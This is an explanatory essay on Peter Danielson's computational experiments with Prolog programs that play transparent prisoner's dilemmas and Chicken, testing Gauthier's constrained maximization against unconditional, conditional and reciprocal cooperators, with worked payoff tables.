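# Computational experiments with moral programs in transparent prisoner's dilemmas

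## The prisoner's dilemma, Gauthier's argument and Danielson's question

Computational experiments with moral programs test claims about morality by turning rules of conduct into computer programs and having them play games against one another. Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, published an early set of such experiments in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His agents were short programs in Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic. They played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. In the basic experiments, each pair played only once, and each program could examine the other's code before moving.

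Danielson wrote the programs to test an argument by another Canadian philosopher, David Gauthier. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a purely self-interested agent has reason to become moral, at least in the limited sense of cooperating with others who will cooperate with it. His argument starts from the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, ran the first recorded experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The game takes its name from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simpler example. Bill has a blue cap and wants Rose's red one, and Rose wants his. Each must decide separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.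 If they swap, both have 2. If both keep their caps, both have 1. If Bill hands his cap over and Rose keeps hers, Rose has two caps, worth 3 to her, and Bill has nothing.

Handing over the cap is cooperation and keeping it is defection. With Bill and Rose replaced by players named Row and Column, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
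|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists use four letters for these payoffs: T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 2 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

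If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, which means that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. Row can reach this conclusion without knowing anything about Column's preferences or intelligence. The same reasoning applies to Column, so two players who reason well get 1 each when they could have had 2. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a later work on programs that read each other's code, restates the same matrix as a game in which a player who defects destroys 2 units of the other's payoff to gain 1.

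Both steps compare Row's moves while holding Column's move fixed. This comparison is right when the players are what *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls opaque to each other, because Column then cannot respond to what Row is like. If Column can inspect Row first, Column's move may depend on what kind of agent Row is. Row's character then affects Row's score through Column's move, which the two steps hold fixed, and Gauthier's argument relies on this effect.

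### Gauthier's argument for transparent agents

Gauthier's interest in the game came from contracts. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, credits him with noticing in 1969 that an agreement without a state to enforce it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each party wants the other to perform but would rather not do so itself. It may be rational to make such an agreement, but there is an old problem in Hobbes about whether it is rational to keep it when breaking it would bring a greater gain. The two-step argument seems to imply that keeping it is not rational.

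Gauthier moved the question from single acts to dispositions, that is, to standing rules that fix how an agent acts towards each kind of partner. He compared two. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest payoff for itself, so in the simultaneous dilemma it always defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return and defects on the rest. (Gauthier also required the terms of cooperation to be fair, a condition that makes no difference in a game as symmetrical as this one.)

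Now let every agent's disposition be fully visible to its partner. A straightforward maximizer meets a constrained maximizer, who sees what it is facing and defects, and both get 1. Two straightforward maximizers also get 1 each. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other, cooperate, and get 2 each. If a fraction *p* of an agent's partners are constrained maximizers and the others are all straightforward maximizers, the averages are:

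- straightforward maximizer: 1
- constrained maximizer: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

The constrained maximizer never does worse, and it does better if it can meet even one other constrained maximizer. An agent that cared only about its own payoff and could choose its disposition before play began would therefore have reason to become a constrained maximizer.

In the transparent game, an agent cannot get the higher payoff of 3 by looking like a constrained maximizer and then defecting. An agent with that plan is a straightforward maximizer, and its partner can see this and defects. The partner cooperates only if it can see that the agent will not defect.

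The argument so far concerns which disposition is most advantageous. Gauthier also claimed, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, that once it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when defecting would bring more. Philosophers have been quite sceptical of this second step. The first step also has a weakness. Sobel points out in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* that Gauthier's chooser treats everyone else's disposition as fixed, and asks what happens to the argument if other agents' dispositions depend on the chooser's own.

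Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. This supports a weaker conclusion than transparency would, namely that constrained maximizers do better if there are enough of them and they are good enough at telling one another from the rest. Transparency is an idealisation for people but can be close to a literal description of computer programs, which is one reason Danielson could test the transparent case.

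### A justification without moral premises

Danielson describes his project as a "fundamental" justification of morality, meaning one that uses no moral concepts in its premises. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of his book, explains why such a justification would be useful. Citing moral reasons to be moral shows only that morality recommends what it recommends, which doesn't help someone who doubts whether morality gives them reasons at all. But if there are non-moral reasons to act morally, a person who ignores them is failing by a standard they already accept.

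Danielson borrows his standard from rational choice theory, which studies how agents should choose means to their ends. He complains in the book that the usual version of the theory "makes morality irrational by definition", since it equates rational choice with unconstrained choice and a moral agent accepts constraints. He leaves the definition alone and looks at results. His method is to build a world with a social problem, put moral and amoral agents in it, and see which do better in terms of their own payoffs. If the moral agents do better, self-interest provides a reason to be that kind of agent.

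Danielson assumes that the agents are selfish because selfish agents make the hardest case for morality, but he does not claim that people are selfish. He concedes that "reductive" would be a less misleading label than "fundamental", since he aims to reduce some instances of the question "why be moral?" to questions about rationality. He does not answer someone who asks why they should be rational.

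Danielson needs a test for "moral" that a tournament can apply, and he uses constraint. An agent counts as moral when it passes up a higher payoff that it could have taken, as a constrained maximizer does when it accepts 2 from a partner it could have exploited for 3. Because the test is so narrow, Danielson's question has a checkable answer. But the test ignores kindness and motive, and a critic could accept every score in the book and still deny that the winning program had anything to do with ethics.

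### Why tit for tat was not enough

Before Danielson, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had used two computer tournaments to study cooperation. He invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round, and reported the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

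In *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, Danielson (1986) reports that he reran Axelrod's first tournament on a computer too small to hold the second. In his version, successful programs grew in number over ten generations, and tit for tat finished with about twice the population of the runner-up. Danielson later spent most of a weekend working on a program that he was sure would beat tit for tat, but he did not succeed.

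Axelrod's programs had access only to their partner's past moves, not to the rule that produced them. Past moves are enough for tit for tat, because there is always another round in which to reply. Over ten rounds against tit for tat with the payoffs above, a player who defects throughout gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. A player who cooperates throughout gets 20. Danielson denies that tit for tat is moral because a player who cooperates with it is giving up a point now to collect more points later, which a straightforward maximizer would also do.

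The two dispositions lead to different moves in the last round, provided that both players know it is the last. A straightforward maximizer defects, for a total of 21. A constrained maximizer facing another constrained maximizer still cooperates, although no later round remains for reward or punishment. A one-shot game has no later round either, which is why Danielson insists that the prisoner's dilemma can show something about morality only in a single meeting with no prospect of future gain. Because a single meeting also provides no past moves to examine, a discriminating agent in Danielson's tournaments relies on the other program's code.

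In 1986 he was still willing to call tit for tat a moral rule, in the sense of a practical rule that an agent might adopt because of a higher principle such as egoism. Philipps objects to the later, narrower usage, arguing that reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality and should not be excluded from the discussion. This is a reasonable point about the word "moral", but it doesn't affect the design of the experiment, because repetition would give every agent a selfish reason to cooperate and make it impossible to see whether constraint by itself benefits an agent.

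### Why the argument needed working programs

Gauthier described his two dispositions in ordinary prose, which Danielson thought left open whether they could exist. In his 1986 paper, Danielson had already praised the requirement that Axelrod's entrants submit their rules as programs, calling it a "welcome standard of clarity". The requirement matters more in the transparent game than in Axelrod's, because transparency lets a rule refer to the partner's rule, which may refer back to it.

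Some pairs of rules that sound sensible are unworkable. Suppose that Row's rule is to do the same as Column, and Column's is to do the opposite of Row. Row's rule requires their moves to match and Column's requires them to differ, so no pair of moves satisfies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if both agents follow the rule "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and nothing in the rule selects one of them. If such agents are written as programs that work out each other's moves before making their own, they may run forever without moving.

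Constrained maximization has the same difficulty. It tells an agent to cooperate if the other will cooperate in return, so when two constrained maximizers meet, each one's move depends on the other's. Yet Gauthier's whole case depends on the payoff of 2 that they are supposed to earn by cooperating. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* calls complete transparency of decision procedures logically inconsistent and proposes a model of partial transparency instead. Danielson's response was more modest. He wrote a program that approximates constrained maximization and cooperates with a copy of itself, which is the pairing Gauthier's argument most needs, although it still cannot be coherently matched with some programs.

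Danielson's other worry was competition. Gauthier's calculation compares only two dispositions, and one that beats a given rival may lose to another that its author never thought of. If some agents cooperate with everybody, a straightforward maximizer no longer scores only 1s. It scores 3 against each of them, while a constrained maximizer scores 2. Danielson found a rival, reciprocal cooperation, that also exploits such agents but still cooperates with its own kind. A tournament lets anyone enter competitors that a prose argument can miss.

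A tournament cannot settle the matter conclusively, because the number of possible programs is unlimited and no design can be tested against them all. In practice, a successful program should score well against a wide variety of likely partners. To score at all, it must arrive at a move, including when it plays a copy of itself.

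## How a program's move can depend on another program

A player in Danielson's experiments is a Prolog program that takes the other player's program as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). It can read the other program's rules or run them to find out what move they produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a program may contain lines that let other programs read and execute it.

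J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) had already described an imaginary tournament of this kind. Howard took the idea from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a whole program) written on their foreheads. Howard's players can recognise each other's types but not each other as individuals, and two players are of the same type if they run the same program. Stored data counts as part of the program, so a player that kept a record of past games would change its own type.

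In such a tournament, a program can run its opponent's program, with itself as the input, to see what the opponent does before choosing a move. Howard points out that if the opponent's program does the same, both will run forever.

### What Prolog contributes

Prolog suits the job because a rule of conduct written in it is both a readable statement and a working program. A Prolog program is a list of facts and if-then rules. When the user asks a question, Prolog searches the list for a way to derive an answer. The example below defines four players and is much simpler than Danielson's own programs.

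```
move(uc, Other, c).
move(ud, Other, d).
move(same, Other, M) :- move(Other, same, M).
move(opposite, Other, c) :- move(Other, opposite, d).
move(opposite, Other, d) :- move(Other, opposite, c).
```

The first line gives the unconditional cooperator (UC) the move c against any partner, and the second gives the unconditional defector (UD) the move d. The symbol `:-` means "if", so the third line gives "same" whatever move its partner makes against it. The last two lines give "opposite" the move that its partner does not make against it. When the user asks for the move of "same" against UD, Prolog uses the third line and looks up UD's move against "same". The second line gives that move as d, so "same" defects.

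Danielson wrote in *Artificial Morality* that Prolog goes "a remarkable way towards that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine". *Rational Choice for Machines* quotes this remark and notes that he also saw limits.

Prolog follows each line of search to its end before trying another, so a rule that leads back to the original question can keep it searching for ever. A "no" from Prolog means only that it found no derivation, and failing to derive that a partner cooperates does not show that the partner defects. Prolog also tests only what follows from the rules as the programmer wrote them, and cannot check whether they capture what Gauthier meant.

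Danielson starts with an informal description of a rule and then writes a program for it. Philipps objects that although the program runs, a reader cannot grasp it intuitively or easily check that it covers every kind of partner.

### Pairs of rules with no outcome, or with two

UC and UD ignore their partners. The other two players do not, and the trouble starts when they meet.

When "same" plays against "opposite", no outcome is consistent, because their moves would have to both match and differ. When two copies of "same" play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent.

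Two copies of "opposite" also have two consistent outcomes. In each, one player cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 3, but the rules do not determine which player defects.

There are 16 ways to assign these four rules to Row and Column. In 12 of them, at least one player ignores its partner, and each of these has exactly one consistent outcome. Of the remaining four, two have no consistent outcome and two have two.

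The rules of "same" and "opposite" contradict each other, so a match between them has no possible outcome, while two copies of "same" allow more than one outcome and merely lack a tie-breaker. In the Prolog illustration, both faults produce an endless loop. To find the move of "same" against a copy of itself, Prolog must first find that very move. With "same" against "opposite", the search takes more steps but also returns to its starting point. A programmer who sees only that the match never finishes cannot tell which fault caused the loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls programs that loop in this way "incoherent" and adds that what happens in a given match depends on the details of implementation.

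### Moving in turn

The circle disappears if one player moves first and the other can see the move before replying. This is the extended, or sequential, prisoner's dilemma. David Hume described a case in the eighteenth century, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but the first to help could not count on being helped in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

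Suppose that Row moves first. Row has only two options, but Column can choose any of the four rules as a way of replying. With Row's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | Column: UC | Column: UD | Column: same | Column: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Every cell now has a definite outcome, but the dilemma remains. Column still gets more by defecting, whatever Row has done. Row can foresee this and defects too. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone) has Row defecting and Column playing UD. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the result is the same if a referee decides at random who goes first, in which case each player needs both an opening move and a rule for replying.

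If Row could see before moving that Column was playing "same", even a straightforward maximizer in Row's place would cooperate, because cooperating would bring 2 and defecting only 1. Only Column would need constraint to cooperate, because Column moves after Row has cooperated and could get 3 by defecting. This is probably why *Rational Choice for Machines* recommends the extended game for explaining the problem of compliance, which is the question of why anyone should keep an agreement once the other side has done its part.

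As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents them, Danielson's results for conditional and reciprocal cooperators are for the simultaneous game with transparent players. Each program examines the other's rule instead of waiting for the other's move. This brings back the circularity that taking turns removed, in which each program's move depends on the other's.

### Nigel Howard's hierarchy of games

Nigel Howard (not the Howard who imagined the tournament) was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically. He avoided the circle by building his games in levels, with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma at the bottom. From any game, he formed two new ones. In one, Row chooses a separate reply, C or D, to each of Column's options in the old game. In the other, Column does the same for each of Row's options. Only one player gets new rules at each step, so a rule always refers to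 options that the other player already had, and never to a rule that refers back to it.

If Column moves up first, the second-level game is the one in the table above, where Column chooses among four rules. If Row then moves up, Row can choose a separate reply to each rule, which gives Row 16 strategies in the third-level game.

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium at the first level, because either player can defect and get 3 instead of 2. At the second level, both players cooperate when Row plays C and Column plays either UC or "same", but neither is an equilibrium. Against UC, Row would gain by defecting. Against "same", Row has no reason to defect, since Column would then defect too, but Column can switch to UD and get 3 because Row's move cannot respond to Column's rule.

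At the third level, Row's move can depend on that switch. Suppose Row cooperates if Column plays "same" and defects against the other three rules. Column's best option is then to play "same" and get 2, since UD would get only 1 and the others 0. Row also gets 2 and cannot gain by changing strategy, because the only other possible payoff against "same" is 1. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Row's strategy amounts to Danielson's reciprocal cooperation.

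The next table adds another strategy that works, Gauthier's constrained maximization, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia: cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did, and otherwise defect.

| Column's rule | Row's move, constrained maximization | Column's payoff | Row's move, reciprocal cooperation | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC | C | 2 | D | 0 |
| UD | D | 1 | D | 1 |
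| same | C | 2 | C | 2 |
| opposite | D | 0 | D | 0 |

Against either strategy, Column can get at most 2, which it gets by playing "same". These are the only two of Row's 16 strategies that can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium. Column must be playing "same", because Row would exploit UC. Row must then cooperate with "same" and defect against UD and "opposite", since Column could otherwise get 3 by playing either of those. Row's treatment of UC makes no difference, because Column cannot get more than 2 by playing it. Howard's analysis therefore shows how conditional rules can sustain cooperation, but it cannot settle the dispute between Gauthier and Danielson, which is about how to treat UC.

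It is also unclear how the equilibrium should guide a player. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how two players would decide which level to play at and which of them would imitate the other. It also asks why either should expect the other to carry out a visible intention when there is something to gain by ignoring it. In *The Solution by General Metagames* (1976), Nigel Howard presented his solution as descriptive, not normative, so these questions are less damaging to him than to someone giving advice. The last question is also less pressing for programs. A program's conditional rule is the procedure that produces its move, so the program has no later chance to reconsider.

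J. V. Howard found that programs could end up on different levels if some ran on fast computers and others on slow ones, and a fast program always had time to work out what a slow one would do. The fast program can then adopt a strategy he calls TAT-FOR-TAT, making the move it forecasts the slow program will make. The slow program therefore gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, even though the players move simultaneously. It faces a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice. But however complicated a program is, another could run for longer and forecast its move, so Howard concludes that no "godlike program" would be superior to all the rest.

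### Philipps's levels of reflection

Philipps counts rules rather than games. A zero-level rule is just a move, and a rule on any higher level responds to the rules on the level below. If a level has *n* rules, a rule on the next level gives one of two replies to each of them, so the next level has 2ⁿ possible rules.

| Level of reflection | What the rule responds to | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
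| 0 | nothing | 2 |
| 1 | the partner's move | 2² = 4 |
| 2 | the partner's first-level rule | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 3 | the partner's second-level rule | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |

The four first-level rules are UC, UD, "same" and "opposite". The 16 second-level rules are the same as Row's 16 strategies in Nigel Howard's third-level game. (The numbers differ because Philipps starts counting at zero.)

Philipps writes a first-level rule as two pairs of letters. In each pair, the first letter is the agent's own move and the second is the partner's, so DC means "defect on a cooperator". The four rules are:

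- UC: CC, CD
- same: CC, DD
- opposite: DC, CD
- UD: DC, DD

Gauthier's rule is "CC, DD": cooperate with those who cooperate and defect on those who defect. Danielson's rule needs a reply to each of the four rules in the list. With the reply written in front, it is:

D(CC, CD), C(CC, DD), D(DC, CD), D(DC, DD)

Philipps shortens this to "C(CC, DD), else D". A merchant who followed this rule would sell at a fair price only to customers who bargained, while one who followed Gauthier's rule would sell at a fair price to everyone but would not give the goods away.

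No first-level rule can reproduce the behaviour of Danielson's rule, which defects against UC but cooperates with "same". UC cooperates, and so does "same", because Danielson's rule cooperates with it. A first-level rule has only one reply to C, so it must either cooperate with both or defect against both. To treat them differently, it would need to know what the partner would have done if it had met with defection.

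Going in the other direction is easier. Philipps writes Gauthier's rule on the second level as:

C(CC, CD), C(CC, DD), D(DC, CD), D(DC, DD)

He treats this as the same rule in a longer form, but it settles two cases that the first-level version left open. When "same" meets a copy of itself, the first-level rules allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and the longer version cooperates. When "same" meets "opposite", the first-level rules have no consistent outcome. The longer version defects and "opposite" then cooperates, so the agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, which is not what "CC, DD" prescribes. The longer version actually follows the rule "do what the partner would do if I cooperated", which agrees with Gauthier's rule wherever Gauthier's gives a single answer.

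Philipps thinks that at least one third-level rule is realistic, though such rules may seem too elaborate to matter. Gauthier called Danielson's reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and anyone who refuses to cooperate with agents of this kind is responding to a second-level rule, and so following a third-level one. Philipps writes this third-level rule as "D(C(CC, DD), else D), else C". As it stands, it cooperates with everyone else, including unconditional defectors, and he accepts that it could survive only with the support of other rules.

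### Two programs on the same level

Philipps's notation makes it easy to see when a match has a definite result. If one player's rule is a level above the other's, the higher rule already specifies a reply to the lower one. For example, Danielson's rule finds "CC, DD" in the list and cooperates, and "CC, DD" then cooperates too. If both rules are on the same level, each needs the other's answer before it can give its own, and Philipps finds that undecidable cases become more common as the players' shared level rises. He regards these cases as part of the problem and thinks it would be wrong to hide them behind an elegant program.

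Philipps's treatment of two agents with Gauthier's rule is harder to accept. He says that they have no difficulty, because each can safely cooperate first and the other will follow. This is sensible advice to two people, but the rule "CC, DD" does not provide for either going first, and it permits mutual defection as readily as mutual cooperation. Philipps has in effect moved the players into the extended game or relied on their preference for 2 over 1. A program has neither the extended game's moves nor that preference unless its author includes them.

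Two agents with Danielson's rule are worse off, according to Philipps, because neither can safely cooperate first. Each would exploit a partner that cooperated unconditionally, so each has reason to distrust the other. A simple Prolog version of the rule would have the same problem. Suppose a program cooperates only if its partner cooperates with UC and defects on UD. "Same" passes this test, but a copy of the program fails because the program defects on UC. The match finishes without a loop, but the two copies defect on each other and get 1 each.

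Philipps concludes from this that being ready to exploit others, if this leads to justified distrust, is not obviously more rational than passing up some chances to exploit them in order to build trust. He suspects, but does not prove, that rationality and morality can never coincide permanently, because an agent can always move to a higher level of reflection where they separate again.

Danielson's own programs for the two rules do cooperate with copies of themselves. He did not restrict his programs to any level, so any program could meet any other. He therefore could not compare a strategy with every alternative on its level, as Nigel Howard's scheme allows.

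## The four main agents and their scores

Four agents are enough to show how Danielson's tournaments work and where he disagrees with Gauthier. The unconditional cooperator (UC) and the unconditional defector (UD) act the same way with every partner. The conditional cooperator (CC) is Danielson's implementation of Gauthier's constrained maximization, and the reciprocal cooperator (RC) is the rival that Danielson proposed.

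### The decision rules

The rules below are in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In each rule, `reply(other, C)` is the move the other program would make if this agent cooperated, and `reply(other, D)` is the move it would make if this agent defected.

```
UC(other):
    return C

UD(other):
    return D

CC(other):
    if reply(other, C) = C
        return C
    otherwise
        return D

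RC(other):
    if reply(other, C) = C and reply(other, D) = D
        return C
    otherwise
        return D
```

UC and UD run no tests. CC tests whether the partner would return cooperation. RC runs the same test, then also tests whether the partner would answer defection with defection. Orr (2000), in a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, describes Danielson's innovation as inventing strategies that are better able to recognise other strategies. RC's second test is a good example because it distinguishes UC from CC. Both pass the first test, so CC treats them alike, but only CC passes the second.

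Orr describes a conditional cooperator (CC) as an agent that cooperates when it recognises a fellow conditional cooperator. Taken literally, this means that CC, like RC, would defect on UC, because UC cooperates unconditionally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which the pseudocode follows, CC cooperates with any partner that would cooperate in return, including UC.

The pseudocode also leaves out the hardest part to program, which is how to work out `reply` when the partner's move depends on this agent's own. Danielson's programs handle this at least well enough to cooperate with their copies. In a 1988 note, Danielson argued that an executable version of a strategy proves it coherent "by simple exemplification", because a program that runs and makes a move shows that the strategy is possible. Pseudocode can't show this, so any scores for CC and RC depend on how his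 working programs behave.

Elder (1993), in an unpublished review of *Artificial Morality*, complains that Danielson's idea of a moral agent is "startlingly empty". Danielson describes his agents as "sets (generators) of actions", and they have no character beyond following rules and seeking benefits for themselves. This is a fair description of the four rules above. The scoring needs nothing more, but Elder's objection is persuasive against applying the scores to people, who may cooperate partly out of loyalty or affection for a particular person.

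### The sixteen pairings

UC cooperates whatever its partner does. It passes CC's test, so CC cooperates with it. It fails RC's second test because it would not defect when its partner defects, so RC defects. UD always defects. UC scores 2 each against CC and its own copy, and 0 each against UD and RC.

UD would defect even against a cooperator, so it fails the first test, and both CC and RC defect against it. UD scores 1 against each of them and against its own copy.

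In the remaining matches, both agents have conditions. In Danielson's working versions, CC and RC cooperate with copies of themselves and with each other, so each agent gets 2.

The table shows all sixteen pairings, with Row's payoff first in each cell. The last column gives Row's total payoff from meeting one agent of each kind, including a copy of itself.

| | UC | UD | CC | RC | Row's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
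| **UC** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 4 |
| **UD** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6 |
| **CC** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 7 |
| **RC** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8 |

These totals come from applying the four rules to the payoffs in the cap-swapping example. They are a reconstruction, not the scores from Danielson's tournament.

UC comes last because two of the other three agents exploit it. UD gets the highest possible payoff against UC, but all its other matches end in mutual defection, including the one against a copy of itself. CC scores one point less than UD against UC but one point more against both CC and RC, so it finishes one point ahead of UD.

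RC outscores CC only because of their games against UC, where RC defects and gets 3 while CC cooperates and gets 2. They score the same against the other three agents. Without UC in the tournament, CC and RC tie at 5 and UD has 3. RC's second test then makes no difference, because every remaining partner that would cooperate if RC cooperated would also defect if RC defected.

### How far the order depends on the payoffs

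Replacing the numbers with letters shows which parts of the ranking hold in every prisoner's dilemma:

- UC: 2R + 2S
- UD: T + 3P
- CC: 3R + P
- RC: T + 2R + P

RC beats CC by T − R and UD by 2(R − P), both of which are positive by definition. Like UD, it exploits UC and defects on UD, but it also cooperates with the two conditional agents.

CC's lead over UD is less secure. It equals 3R − 2P − T, which is 1 with the payoffs used here. If the temptation T rose from 3 to 4 and the other payoffs stayed the same, UD and CC would tie, and with any higher T, UD would score more. A single agent that cooperates with everybody can therefore make constant defection more profitable than Gauthier's rule. RC does not have this problem because it scores as much against UC as UD does.

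When CC meets UC, both get 2, but when RC meets UC, RC gets 3 and UC gets 0. RC therefore earns 1 more than CC does against UC, while UC gets 2 less. UC's loss is part of the reason for Gauthier's "moral monster" remark, although the tournament counts only what each agent earns for itself.

In some prisoner's dilemmas, one player exploiting the other produces a higher combined payoff than mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes these games, in which R is less than half of T + S, from those in which R is at least half. With R = 2 and S = 0, R falls below half of T + S when T is above 4. Two agents could then do better on average by tossing a coin to decide which of them defects, and universal cooperation would no longer be the obvious standard for judging them.

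Matches between copies also affect the result. Without them, the totals are UC 2, UD 5, CC 5 and RC 6, so RC still wins by one point. CC loses its lead over UD because it earned 2 by cooperating with its own copy, while UD earned only 1 against its own.

### Danielson's own tournament

Danielson discusses the two conditional agents in separate chapters of *Artificial Morality*, chapter 4 ("Conditional Co-Operation") and chapter 5 ("Reciprocal Co-Operation"). Both are in a part of the book on rational constraint, and a chapter called "A Moral Monster?" follows them. The tournament also includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma, such as Chicken.

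According to Elder, Danielson used a method like Axelrod's, in which each player meets every player with a different strategy in turn. The aim was to find which players did best over the long run. If Elder's description is exact, matches between copies of the same strategy did not count, and the second set of totals reflects the format better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Danielson's version of CC cooperated with UC and with itself, and defected on UD. His version of RC did as well as CC against UD, CC and its own copy, and did better against UC, where it got T instead of R. These results match the bottom two rows of the table. Elder's and the encyclopedia's accounts support RC's advantage over CC, but neither gives the tournament's scores, so they don't show how large the advantage was.

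In his 1988 notes, Danielson remarks that he had previously argued for a version of CC over RC in Axelrod's setting, where the same players meet repeatedly. He refers to his earlier paper on tit for tat, which, like CC, keeps cooperating with an unconditional cooperator (UC) and never tries to exploit it. His ranking probably differs between the two settings partly because agents have different information in each. An agent that sees only past moves cannot tell UC from tit for tat while both are cooperating. To find out, it has to defect, and if its partner is tit for tat, the partner will retaliate. A program that can read its partner's code can tell the two apart without defecting.

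RC scores at least as high as any other agent against each of the four partners in the table, but a fifth design that refused to cooperate with RC could change the ranking. Orr reports that an essay by Burkholder defends a theorem of Axelrod's that there is "no uniquely most advantageous kind of agent" independent of what the others are like.

### The same agents in Chicken

In Chicken, two teenagers drive towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving is cooperation and driving straight is defection. If both drive straight, they crash. Philipps agrees with Danielson that this game matters to morality as much as the prisoner's dilemma does.

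The order of the payoffs changes from T > R > P > S to T > R > S > P. Mutual defection is now the worst outcome, and cooperating with a defector is only the second worst. Exchanging the values of P and S gives this game:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defection no longer dominates, because a player facing a defector now gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a cooperator, the player still does better by defecting, which gets 3 instead of 2.

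Philipps thinks Chicken fits two kinds of situation. One is competition, in which two rivals can ruin each other but the first to withdraw is at a disadvantage. The other is the upkeep of a common good. He borrows an example from Taylor and Ward about two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. The dike will hold against a coming storm tide if either farmer reinforces it. If they share the work, neither loses much time. If only one does it, the other gains a day's earnings. If neither does, the sea floods both their fields. Defecting in the first situation means doing something, such as driving straight on, and in the second it means doing nothing.

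If the four agents make the same moves as before, their scores in Chicken follow easily from the earlier table. Every payoff of 0 becomes 1 and every payoff of 1 becomes 0:

| | Total in the prisoner's dilemma | Total in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **UC** | 4 | 6 |
| **UD** | 6 | 3 |
| **CC** | 7 | 6 |
| **RC** | 8 | 7 |

RC still wins, again because of the points it gains against UC. UC rises from last place to a tie with CC, and UD drops to the bottom because three of its four matches now end in crashes.

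CC and RC also defect against UD, although either could have had 1 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, CC seems sure of at least P in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as it and its partner can both reach a move, because it never cooperates with a defector. In Chicken, P is the worst payoff, so this guarantee does not protect CC, and only UC can be sure of avoiding P.

### Threats, promises and the bully

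Philipps argues that the best way to get cooperation is with promises in a prisoner's dilemma and with threats in Chicken. Suppose a player announces that it will defect, and its partner believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so the threat only ensures that both defect. In Chicken, these two payoffs are reversed, so the partner cooperates.

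In both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a partner who believes a promise to cooperate can get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting. A straightforward maximizer would defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise therefore works only on a partner with some willingness to be fair, as Philipps recognises. A threat in Chicken works even on a completely selfish partner.

Philipps gives the four simple rules from his first level of reflection different names in the two games:

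| Rule | In the prisoner's dilemma | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| UC | the naive | the soft |
| same | the reliable | the righteous |
| opposite | the inconsistent | the bully |
| UD | the cautious | the tough |

The moral character of a rule can depend greatly on the game, as the names show. Matching the partner's move is reliable when it means keeping a bargain with those who keep theirs. In Chicken, the same rule describes a driver who enters a junction on a green light even though another car is coming from the side. Philipps admits to mixed feelings about this driver.

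The bully defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma this is foolish, because the bully gets 0 from every defector. In Chicken it is the most profitable response to either move, earning 3 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, so no other rule can do better against UC and UD. A straightforward maximizer that could see its partner's move in advance would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it would behave like the bully.

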